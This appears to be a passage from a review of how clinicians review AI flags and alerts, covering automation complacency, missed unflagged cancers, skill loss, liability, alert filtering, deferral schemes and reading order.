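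The experiment does not show whether jurors blamed the radiologist less for reading the scan twice or for reading it before seeing the AI result. That distinction would matter to a hospital with too few radiologists for two full readings. Participants also judged the case from a short description instead of sitting through a trial. Even so, a difference of 22 percentage points is large, and more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. The researchers mention an earlier experiment in which telling jurors the AI's error rate seemed to reduce the blame. A radiologist who dismisses a flag from a tool with a PPV of 10% would have good reason to want the jury to know that figure.

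No participant judged a radiologist who had followed a wrong flag, so the experiment doesn't measure the legal risk of doing so. For most findings, that risk is probably smaller than the one it did measure. A patient who has an unnecessary scan is less likely to sue than one with brain damage, and may never learn that the flag was wrong. In the earlier example of reasoned discounting, acting on a flag was worthwhile if the PPV was above 9%. If fear of a lawsuit doubles the apparent benefit of acting, that threshold falls to about 5%. The reviewer will then order scans even for flags that are wrong 19 times in 20, which protects the reviewer but leaves patients worse off overall.

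Following AI advice does not protect a doctor in every case. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was when the patient had been harmed after chemotherapy. The physicians stood in for the medical experts German courts rely on heavily.

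When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US participants rated a doctor who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and one who rejected it 4.74. German physicians showed a similar gap, 6.03 against 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. The US results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested the same scenarios on 2,000 US adults.

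The usual response to a flag, such as ordering another scan, often counts as standard care. If these results carry over from drug doses to flags, accepting a flag would be legally safer than rejecting it, unless the flag suggested an unusual action.

Hospitals also face legal pressure. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports two studies, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim at the University of Cambridge, that compared reactions to harm involving AI with reactions to harm involving only a human physician. When AI was involved, participants held the hospital more responsible and said they were more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker if the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

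This gives hospitals a reason to show that a person took an active part in each decision. A record of the reviewer's own reading, made before the flag appeared, would be much better evidence than a click on "confirm". Requiring a written reason only for overrides would make it even easier to accept a wrong flag.

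## Why reviewers miss what was not flagged

Reviewers can check a doubtful flag by looking again at the marked spot, but when the software misses a finding, nothing prompts a second look. They have to notice the abnormality themselves, even though the absence of a flag suggests that nothing is there. In experiments with mammograms, experienced readers using the software found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers working without it. Explanations include automation complacency and the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

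### Complacency in a flight simulator

The evidence on complacency began in aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the software detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

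After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose software varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. So they could spot the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey developed this into a general account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the software is handling to those it isn't. This would explain why a heavy workload makes complacency worse. A radiologist with 40 scans waiting, for example, has less time to search a lung the software left unmarked.

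Their review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Expertise helps a radiologist recognise a nodule they are looking at, but it doesn't ensure that they look at it. Experienced users of the software have also seen more unmarked scans turn out to be normal, which gives them a reason to search the next one less thoroughly.

### Rare findings

People also miss rare things when no software is involved. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

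Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, where radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers, they missed 12% of the cancers. They may also have read more carefully in a special session, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference.

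Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on how well radiologists could separate abnormal from normal images, measured by the area under the ROC curve. That measure stays the same if radiologists only become more reluctant to call images abnormal, so they could still have missed a larger share of abnormal images at low prevalence.

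Flagging software makes findings rarer among the reports it leaves unflagged. In the invented example of 1,000 reports, 2% described an aneurysm, but only two of the 970 unflagged reports did, or 0.2%. Anyone who checks the unflagged reports is therefore looking for something about ten times rarer than in the full set, and more sensitive software would make it rarer still.

### Cancers left unmarked on mammograms

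Early clinical evidence of omission errors came from studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A British trial of one CAD product with 50 readers had found no significant effect on their average sensitivity or specificity, but it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine of those cases unmarked and marking only the wrong areas in the other 11.

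Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks. Nineteen others read the same cases without them.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

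Readers with computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the images. After the researchers excluded six such cases, readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The researchers added the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer normal cases, so they may have been more reluctant to recall women to begin with. But the gap was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 21 for unmarked ones after the exclusions, and a general reluctance would not readily explain the other 12 points.

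Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could cause these errors in two ways. A reader may stop searching early and never see the cancer, or may see something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. In the second case, the reader would be using the software for diagnosis, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas. When the researchers reanalysed the earlier trial, they found that readers who had been unsure about a normal case tended to be closer to the correct decision when they saw it with CAD. The absence of marks may therefore have correctly reassured these readers.

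Few readers seem to have noticed how often the software failed. It missed 20 cancers in this set, compared with about five in each earlier set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

### Recent software

Taib, Partridge and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Automation bias in action* (2026), using a current commercial product and the same readers in both conditions. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

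This is better evidence than the CAD study because differences between groups of readers cannot explain the drop. But everyone read without AI first, so any general change in the readers between the two rounds would look like an effect of the software. One sign of such a change is that the readers correctly cleared more of the 14 normal cases that the software had wrongly flagged. The share rose from 21% to 39%, when it should have fallen if they had simply followed the software.

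The scores may explain some of this. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did when they saw the scores. A low score can reassure a reader much as the absence of a mark can, and in this case the reassurance was correct.

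The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. In cases where the software had missed a cancer, they fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about 6%. Fixations were also slightly shorter in some cases, but the sources differ on which ones. Taib and colleagues reported this for wrongly flagged cases in their conference abstract, while AuntMinnie's account of the later journal article gives it for missed cancers. These small changes seem to fit readers seeing a suspicious area and dismissing it better than readers hardly searching. But a fixation rate for the whole case does not show whether anyone looked at the cancer itself.

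Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that only false AI suggestions changed the readers' visual search. This is puzzling if missing marks make readers complacent, because readers can't tell whether the software was right to leave a case unmarked and would be expected to search less either way. The set contained only six normal cases that the software had correctly left unmarked, so the study may have been too small to detect reduced search in those cases.

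### What the errors cost overall

A large drop in sensitivity for unmarked cancers may have little effect on the total number found. If the radiologist reads every scan,

Overall sensitivity = s × f + (1 − s) × u

where s is the software's sensitivity, f is the share of flagged cancers the radiologist recognises, and u is the share of unflagged cancers the radiologist finds. If u falls from 71% to 39%, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, and the software's sensitivity is 90%, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 percentage points. The radiologist can make up for this by recognising 3.6 percentage points more of the flagged cancers. With a software sensitivity of 65%, the proportion in the test set, the loss would be 11 points and f would have to rise by 17.

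Average results can therefore hide omission errors. Software may help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them miss some that they would have found alone. This harms patients whose abnormalities the software is bad at detecting. If most of them are from one group or have one type of tumour, those patients may be worse off as a whole even when the average improves.

### Loss of skill

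These experiments measured how people perform with the software. Doctors who rely on it may also perform worse when it is off. The main evidence for this comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced software to detect polyps (growths in the bowel). They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

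Sánchez reports the results for colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists:

| | Colonoscopies without AI | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

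The study was observational and compared two periods rather than doctors with and without exposure to AI. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. A similar group of doctors who never used the software would have helped rule out these explanations. Sánchez, whose search was last updated in August 2026, classes the finding as an early signal and found no other direct study of skill loss from AI, so the result has yet to be replicated.

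Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively without the boxes, yet still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. Three months of data are not enough to tell which of these happened.

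The finding also has to be weighed against the benefit of the software when it is in use. Two randomised trials that Sánchez cites found gains in detection of roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. A clinic that gained 9 points in colonoscopies with AI and lost 6 in those without would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. With a gain of 14 points, the threshold would be 30%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different countries, but they suggest that skill loss matters most where doctors often work without the software.

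### Errors that leave no record

A hospital's records show who dismissed a correct flag and when, but if a reviewer misses an unflagged finding, the records look the same as a healthy patient's. Only another reading, such as the one UK Biobank arranged, or a later illness reveals the error. Asking reviewers reveals little, since few of the teleradiologists surveyed about their bleed detector admitted to searching unmarked scans less thoroughly.

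Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a possible safety indicator but warns that a rate near zero may reflect either unthinking acceptance or accurate software. Override rates can also mislead about omission errors, because they can improve as those errors increase. In the earlier threshold example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut a perfect reviewer's override rate from 81% to 42% and shrink the queue by three quarters, but it would also increase the number of missed aneurysms from 10 to 30.

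If reviewers see only flagged cases, u in the formula is zero and overall sensitivity is s × f. With software that flags 90% of aneurysms and a reviewer who recognises 95% of those (an invented figure), overall sensitivity is 85.5%. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise this above 90%. Complacency is irrelevant to the other 10%, because reviewers never see those cases.

### Lapse or sensible use of attention?

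The word "complacency" implies that the reviewer did something wrong. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove this, because a person who checks a reliable system exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures. Alberdi and colleagues also consider that their readers may have behaved rationally, citing research on warning systems in which doing nothing when no warning sounds can be cost-effective, even though it means missing some hazards.

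The CAD product's accuracy figures support this. With a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of 27%, a mark raises the odds of cancer by only about 23%, while the absence of marks lowers them by about 63%. The absence of marks is therefore more informative than their presence. At a prevalence of 1%, only about one unmarked case in 270 would be a cancer, so a busy reader in the clinic could reasonably spend less time on unmarked cases. The same habit led to many errors in the experiment, which was designed to include the software's failures and in which one unmarked case in three was a cancer.

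Other evidence fits the idea that people allocate attention sensibly. In the flight simulator, participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. In an eye-tracking study announced by the radiology society RSNA (2025), AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them give more of their attention to suspicious areas. If reading takes no longer than before, they must give less attention to the rest of the image.

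Sensible allocation of attention is a weaker explanation for the simulator's constant condition, because that condition included software with consistently low reliability, which people should have watched more closely. In the CAD study, readers with CAD also recognised no more of the correctly marked cancers than readers without it, so any attention they saved on unmarked cases does not seem to have helped them with the marked ones.

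An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how often the software misses findings and telling reviewers the rate. Reviewers who allocate attention sensibly would search unmarked scans longer when the software misses more, and would spend the time they save with reliable software on other useful work. Complacent reviewers would search too little at every rate, even with time to spare. To judge how much is too little, the researchers would need to estimate how many findings another minute of searching would reveal and what else the reviewer could have done with that minute.

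Hospital reviewers seldom know how often the AI misses findings, so even a sensible reviewer may misdirect their attention. The CAD readers had learned from earlier sets that the software missed few cancers, and several did not notice when it began to miss far more. It seems unfair to call this a lapse, since the cases came without answers and the readers had little else to go on.

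## Reducing the number of flags without losing true findings

A hospital can filter out some wrong flags before a reviewer sees them, but the filter will usually remove a few correct ones too. Suppose software raises 1,000 flags, 50 of them correct, and a filter removes 400, including one correct flag. The reviewer now checks 600 flags, finds 49 patients and misses one. PPV rises from 5% to 8.2%, so the reviewer checks about 12 flags per true finding instead of 20. At 10 minutes a review, the filter saves about 67 hours.

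Under the rule for reasoned discounting, checking the removed flags is worthwhile only if finding the one patient among them matters more than avoiding 399 wasted reviews. It clearly doesn't if the flags concern repeated blood tests, but 67 hours of a coordinator's time seems reasonable for finding an aneurysm close to rupture. The answer also depends on whether reviewers can keep up. A reviewer who has time for only 600 of the 1,000 flags, taken in random order, would find about 30 of the 50 patients without the filter and 19 more with it.

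Filtering out flags saves reviewers time, but the harm falls on patients whose true findings are lost, and they will never know that a filter removed the flag. Neither the reviewers nor the filter's supplier should therefore decide alone what share of true findings it is acceptable to lose. Clinicians who treat the condition are better placed to judge the harm of a late diagnosis, and the hospital's management should record the loss it accepts before switching the filter on. They also need better evidence than one loss among 50 correct flags, which is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from almost zero to 11%.

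### Learning from dismissed alerts

Hospitals can find exceptions missing from their alert rules by studying which alerts clinicians dismiss. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 3 million alerts from 2019 and 2020 at Vanderbilt, a university hospital in Tennessee. The researchers trained models to predict whether the user would accept each alert, and the best one had an AUC of 0.919. They then used the model to identify conditions that made acceptance less likely, such as a breast cancer screening alert appearing for a patient in hospice care. This suggests excluding hospice patients from that rule.

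The process produced 1,727 suggestions, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Together, the 96 changes would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3%.

Only one in 18 suggestions counted as helpful, so somebody has to vet the suggestions before changing any rules. The hospital says the changes would have maintained patient safety. That claim is based on staff's judgement of the rules, since the researchers compared the suggestions with past changes and interviews but did not follow patients.

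Software can also filter each alert as it arises. *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance* (Baron, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied 60,399 alerts about duplicate laboratory tests at eight US hospitals. Clinicians were less likely to cancel the duplicate test if the patient's earlier result had been abnormal, or if they had ordered the duplicate outside a visit, such as during a phone call. The best model had an AUC of 0.82. Using it to suppress alerts could have prevented more than 1,900 of them while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests.

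That is about ten alerts avoided for each extra test, compared with 400 flags for each missed patient in the opening example. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because an extra blood test usually does little harm.

Clinicians' individual habits also affected whether they complied with alerts. A filter that accounts for these habits sends fewer alerts to a doctor who dismisses nearly all of them, and it may withhold some that would have changed the doctor's mind.

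### When the dismissal was the mistake

A model trained on clinicians' past responses to alerts predicts what they did, which may differ from what they should have done. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 alerts appear at night, 15 of them correct, and that overworked night staff dismiss all 300. A filter trained on these responses would remove every night-time alert, including the 15 correct ones. The hospital's log would not show this loss, because staff had accepted none of those alerts. Later records could not show it either, because they would contain no responses to the removed alerts.

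Such errors may be common. In the study of clinicians around Boston described earlier, the researchers considered nearly half of the overrides inappropriate. The Vanderbilt researchers found that some dismissals pointed to problems with workflow, education or staffing. Suppressing those alerts would hide the problems.

Recorded acceptances can also mislead. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* notes that many physicians who changed a prescription after an alert later re-entered the original one. The researchers counted the response as an override if the physician did this within 48 hours, but a simple log would record it as an acceptance.

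An alert can also be useful even if clinicians usually dismiss it. *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests* found that doctors in a heart surgery department cancelled only 24% of unnecessary hepatitis B tests after an alert. But when the alerts began, the share of unnecessary repeat tests fell by 4% and its steady rise stopped. A filter that suppressed alerts with a low predicted chance of being accepted might have removed most of these alerts.

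Expert judgements are a better basis for training but take more work. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), 15 physicians assessed 222 alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three agreed. That required 666 judgements, or about 55 hours at an assumed five minutes each. A hospital that lacks the staff time to do this for every alert could have experts judge a random sample of dismissed alerts, which would at least show how often the log is wrong.

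Filters can be tested on simulated patients, whose true condition is known. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) describes a filter for alerts from patients monitored at home, and reports that 74% to 99% of such alerts are false. In simulated cases, the filter correctly resolved 83.7% of false positives. If 900 of 1,000 alerts were false, this would leave 147 false alerts and raise PPV from 10% to about 40%, provided that the filter kept all 100 correct alerts. The 83.7% figure does not measure how many correct alerts the filter keeps.

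The filter also had to decide every case. *Veritas-RPM* counts this as an advantage because no undecided cases go back to staff. But this requirement forces a guess when the evidence conflicts, and the paper traces all of the filter's wrong escalations to cases with overlapping signals.

### Two thresholds

Software with two thresholds can clear cases that score below the lower one, escalate those above the upper one, and send the doubtful cases in between to a reviewer. Moving the thresholds further apart gives reviewers more work and leaves fewer decisions to the software alone.

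Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), an early system that learned when to hand cases over. CoDoC uses the confidence score from an existing image model to decide whether to rely on that model's prediction or give the case to a clinician (*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). Compared with double reading in a British breast-screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers. Google DeepMind described the medical setting as hypothetical.

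Handing over every case the model is unsure about is not always best. *MPD²-Router* (2026), on glaucoma screening, points out that a system must also consider whether a person is likely to improve the outcome. If the model is right in 70% of cases with a certain score and clinicians are right in 65% of them, handing these cases over adds both work and errors. The rule for a useful handover is therefore:

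Hand over if P(clinician is right | score) − P(software is right | score) > cost of the review

Here the burden of a review is measured on the same scale as the benefit of a correct decision. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital would also give missed diseases more weight.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds another choice. The system can decide alone, or give a reader the case with or without the AI's output. Withholding the output could help when it is likely to mislead the reader.

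### Mammograms the AI is sure about

Because neural networks tend to be overconfident, Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used a separate measure of uncertainty alongside the probability of cancer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that they applied it to 41,469 past screening examinations. When uncertainty was low, the AI's result alone determined whether the woman would be recalled for more tests. When it was high, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

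| | Two radiologists read every examination | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI separated cancers from normal cases better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). In two of the published examples, the AI scored a cancer too low for recall, but the mammogram would still have gone to radiologists because the AI's uncertainty was high. In a third, the AI was certain but wrong, and the scheme would have missed an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman. One of the two radiologists who originally read that mammogram had also judged it normal.

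The 38% reduction in examinations read by radiologists probably overstates the time saved, since the remaining ones may be harder. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations about which the AI was uncertain. Examinations of younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in this group. Verboom calls for a prospective trial to measure reading time. She also told AJMC (2025) that the figures may not apply directly to countries such as the US, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

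Cancers were no more common in the uncertain examinations left for radiologists than in the full set. There were 8.6 cancers per 1,000 uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones. This scheme therefore reduces the number of scans a radiologist reads, but it would not counter the tendency to miss rare findings.

The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the examinations the AI would recall. This would add little work. Nineteen per cent of 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations is about 4.5, so the share of examinations read by radiologists would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. The researchers, quoted by AJMC, proposed a similar scheme in which the AI decides alone only when its prediction of low risk is certain.

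Nearly all of the time saved therefore comes from women whom the AI clears. Radiologists should read a random sample of these women's examinations to check for missed cancers, although this would use some of the time saved.

### When the software withholds its prediction

Withholding an unreliable prediction can protect reviewers from a wrong suggestion, but telling them it was withheld may do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had withheld its prediction missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. The clinicians may have taken the withheld prediction as a sign that there was little to find. *OmniMed-Jev* concludes that withholding predictions shifts errors from the software to the clinician without removing them.

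That conclusion seems too general, given the evidence from mammography and CoDoC that selective deferral can maintain or improve accuracy. But those results came from combining the software's decisions with readings that radiologists had already made, so no radiologist knew that the software was uncertain. A hospital that plans to send reviewers only uncertain cases should test how they perform when they know the software was uncertain.

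### Sending reviewers the cases with too little evidence

Most of these schemes depend on a model's confidence in its own answer. Another approach is to check whether the record contains enough information to support any answer. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to diagnoses, but a hospital could try it with flags.

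A small language model questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis. The same model then rated, on a five-level scale, whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. The researchers hid the proposed diagnosis and its reasoning during this rating so that a plausible but wrong explanation could not raise the score. The system accepted the highest-rated half of the cases and sent the rest to clinicians. In the liver cancer tests, the model worked from real patients' records instead of questioning simulated patients.

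| Test cases | All diagnoses correct | Correct in the accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, records without imaging (181) | 79.0% | 84.6% |
| Nine groups of specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% |

In the first set, only three of the 88 wrong diagnoses were in the accepted half. Clinicians would have found an error in about one of every three cases they reviewed, compared with one in six if they had reviewed everything.

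A model can misinterpret a case even when it has sufficient evidence. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had a high rating, but the model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. When the researchers repeated the consultation four times, the model gave the correct diagnosis each time. Repetition corrected some errors of this kind, but when crucial imaging was missing, the model kept making the same mistake.

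The most useful part of the method for other hospitals may be the test before launch. The hospital first fixes the share of cases to accept without review, the minimum share of these that must be correct (95% in the study) and the level of statistical confidence. It then tries the system on local cases with known diagnoses. The system may accept cases without review only if the lower confidence limit for the share correct reaches the target. If there are no errors among m accepted cases, this limit is

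m ÷ (m + 1.645²)

so the hospital needs at least 52 accepted cases without an error. With 60 cases, a single error lowers the limit to 92.9% and the system fails. The hospital can then try five repeated consultations per patient, and if that fails too, clinicians review everything. In the mixed-specialty test, no version of the system passed, even with larger models and a target of 90%.

A target of 95% still allows one wrong diagnosis in 20 accepted cases. When Qiu and colleagues raised it to 98%, more than 85% of the simulated launches in the two acute sets ended with clinicians reviewing every case, partly because 300 local cases were too few to establish such high accuracy. The study was retrospective and did not measure clinicians' review time, so it cannot show how much work the method saves. Sun, a co-lead author, works for the medical device company Mindray, which according to the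 paper did not fund the study or influence its design.

Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the model's diagnosis from the reviewing clinician to prevent automation bias, and showing only the evidence and a warning of low reliability. Hiding the diagnosis should reduce the influence of wrong suggestions, but the warning resembles the notice that the model had abstained, which seems to have harmed performance in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Testing the display with and without the warning would show whether to include it.

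### How the remaining flags reach people

An alert's format can affect workload as much as the rule that triggers it does. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020) examined a rule-based reminder at Duke Health in North Carolina that prompted outpatient staff to record how patients prefer to learn about their care. The reminder was on an optional screen, and popped up if staff tried to close the record without completing the task. In February 2020, Duke added a yellow banner that stayed visible throughout the record.

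Over the next 19 weeks, the reminder fired an average of 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12 before the change. Completion of the task fell from 58% to 40%, though it improved in 98 of the 686 clinics. The COVID-19 pandemic began to disrupt the clinics shortly after the change, so Douthit and colleagues do not conclude that the banner caused the fall.

They suspect that many of the extra alerts were logged because the banner refreshed whenever staff moved to another part of the record. If so, one person looking at one banner could generate several alerts in the log. A hospital that compares alert counts before and after such a change should therefore also count how many patients each staff member received alerts about.

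Passive displays let clinicians continue working. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes reminders of duplicate orders that appear within the order form and turn it into a visual checklist. The paper suggests displaying machine-learning predictions in the same way and argues that imperfect accuracy would be tolerable because a person still makes the decision. A wrong passive reminder also takes little of the clinician's time, so a lower PPV may be acceptable. But clinicians can overlook passive displays, as the Australian junior doctors did with icons, so an urgent finding may still need an interruptive alert.

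Limiting the software to one alert per patient removes repeat alerts without dropping any flagged patient. This could spare clinicians many of the wrong alerts from Epic's sepsis model, which can flag the same patient repeatedly. But a doctor may correctly dismiss the alert at noon and then receive none when the patient deteriorates that night. The hospital could therefore allow another alert after a set time or a clear rise in the score. For findings that can wait, a work queue can combine all flags about a patient into one entry, provided someone has time set aside to review it.

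Before launch, the hospital can run the software silently, recording flags without sending them to anyone. This shows how many alerts clinicians would receive, which the THIRST researchers learned only after launch, when they had to remove a trigger. The hospital can also test a filter silently. Reviewers continue to check every flag while the software records which ones the filter would have removed, and the hospital then counts how many of those were correct.

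Under the formula used by Qiu and colleagues, the hospital would need 1,080 removed flags without a single correct one to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 400 removed flags is correct. A filter would usually fail this test if one in 400 of the flags it removed was correct, so it would have to do clearly better than that to pass. If the filter removes 40% of flags, the silent run needs 2,700 flags. That takes about six weeks at Northwestern's 63 flags a day, but more than a year and a half at the four or five cases a day estimated for UK Biobank. The filter would then save UK Biobank fewer than two reviews a day, so it would be simpler to keep checking every flag.

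## Keeping reviewers attentive and measuring their errors

Filtering reduces the number of flags, but reviewers can still accept or dismiss the remaining ones without much thought. A hospital can arrange the work so that reviewers form their own view of each case, and it can measure how often they are wrong. Most of these methods take time, and few are supported by strong evidence from hospitals.

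### Reading the scan first

A radiologist who has to record a decision before seeing the AI output cannot start from its answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI output with the image. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

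| | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Findings scored just above the AI's threshold that they reported | 48% | 40% |
| Findings scored just below it that they reported | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (findings experts tend to agree on) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (same findings) | 62% | 66% |
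| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The AI was almost equally confident in findings just above and just below its threshold, but a red triangle marked only those above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported findings just above the threshold 28 percentage points more often than those just below. Among radiologists who read the images before seeing the output, the gap was 15 points. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists checked these carefully either way.

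Reading first gave some protection against wrong AI output but reduced the benefit of correct output. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group. Once radiologists had committed to a diagnosis, they revised only about 5% of the decisions on which they disagreed with the AI. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. Committing to an answer first may therefore weaken automation bias but strengthen confirmation bias.

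Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the study was so small that it could have missed a difference of more than a minute. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, and they also found no clear difference in time. Cases took 631 seconds on average when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

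Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% without AI. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's opinion first. This AI was at least as accurate as the physicians, and the trial did not plant wrong advice, so it is a weak test of whether reading the case before seeing the AI's opinion prevents commission errors. Physicians also pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and its supposedly independent opinion seemed to follow those answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the reviewer's reading from the software until the software has finished.

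The list of waiting cases must not show the AI's result. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist which examinations the AI had labelled normal. Some read all the examinations labelled normal in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest.

### Steps that interrupt quick acceptance

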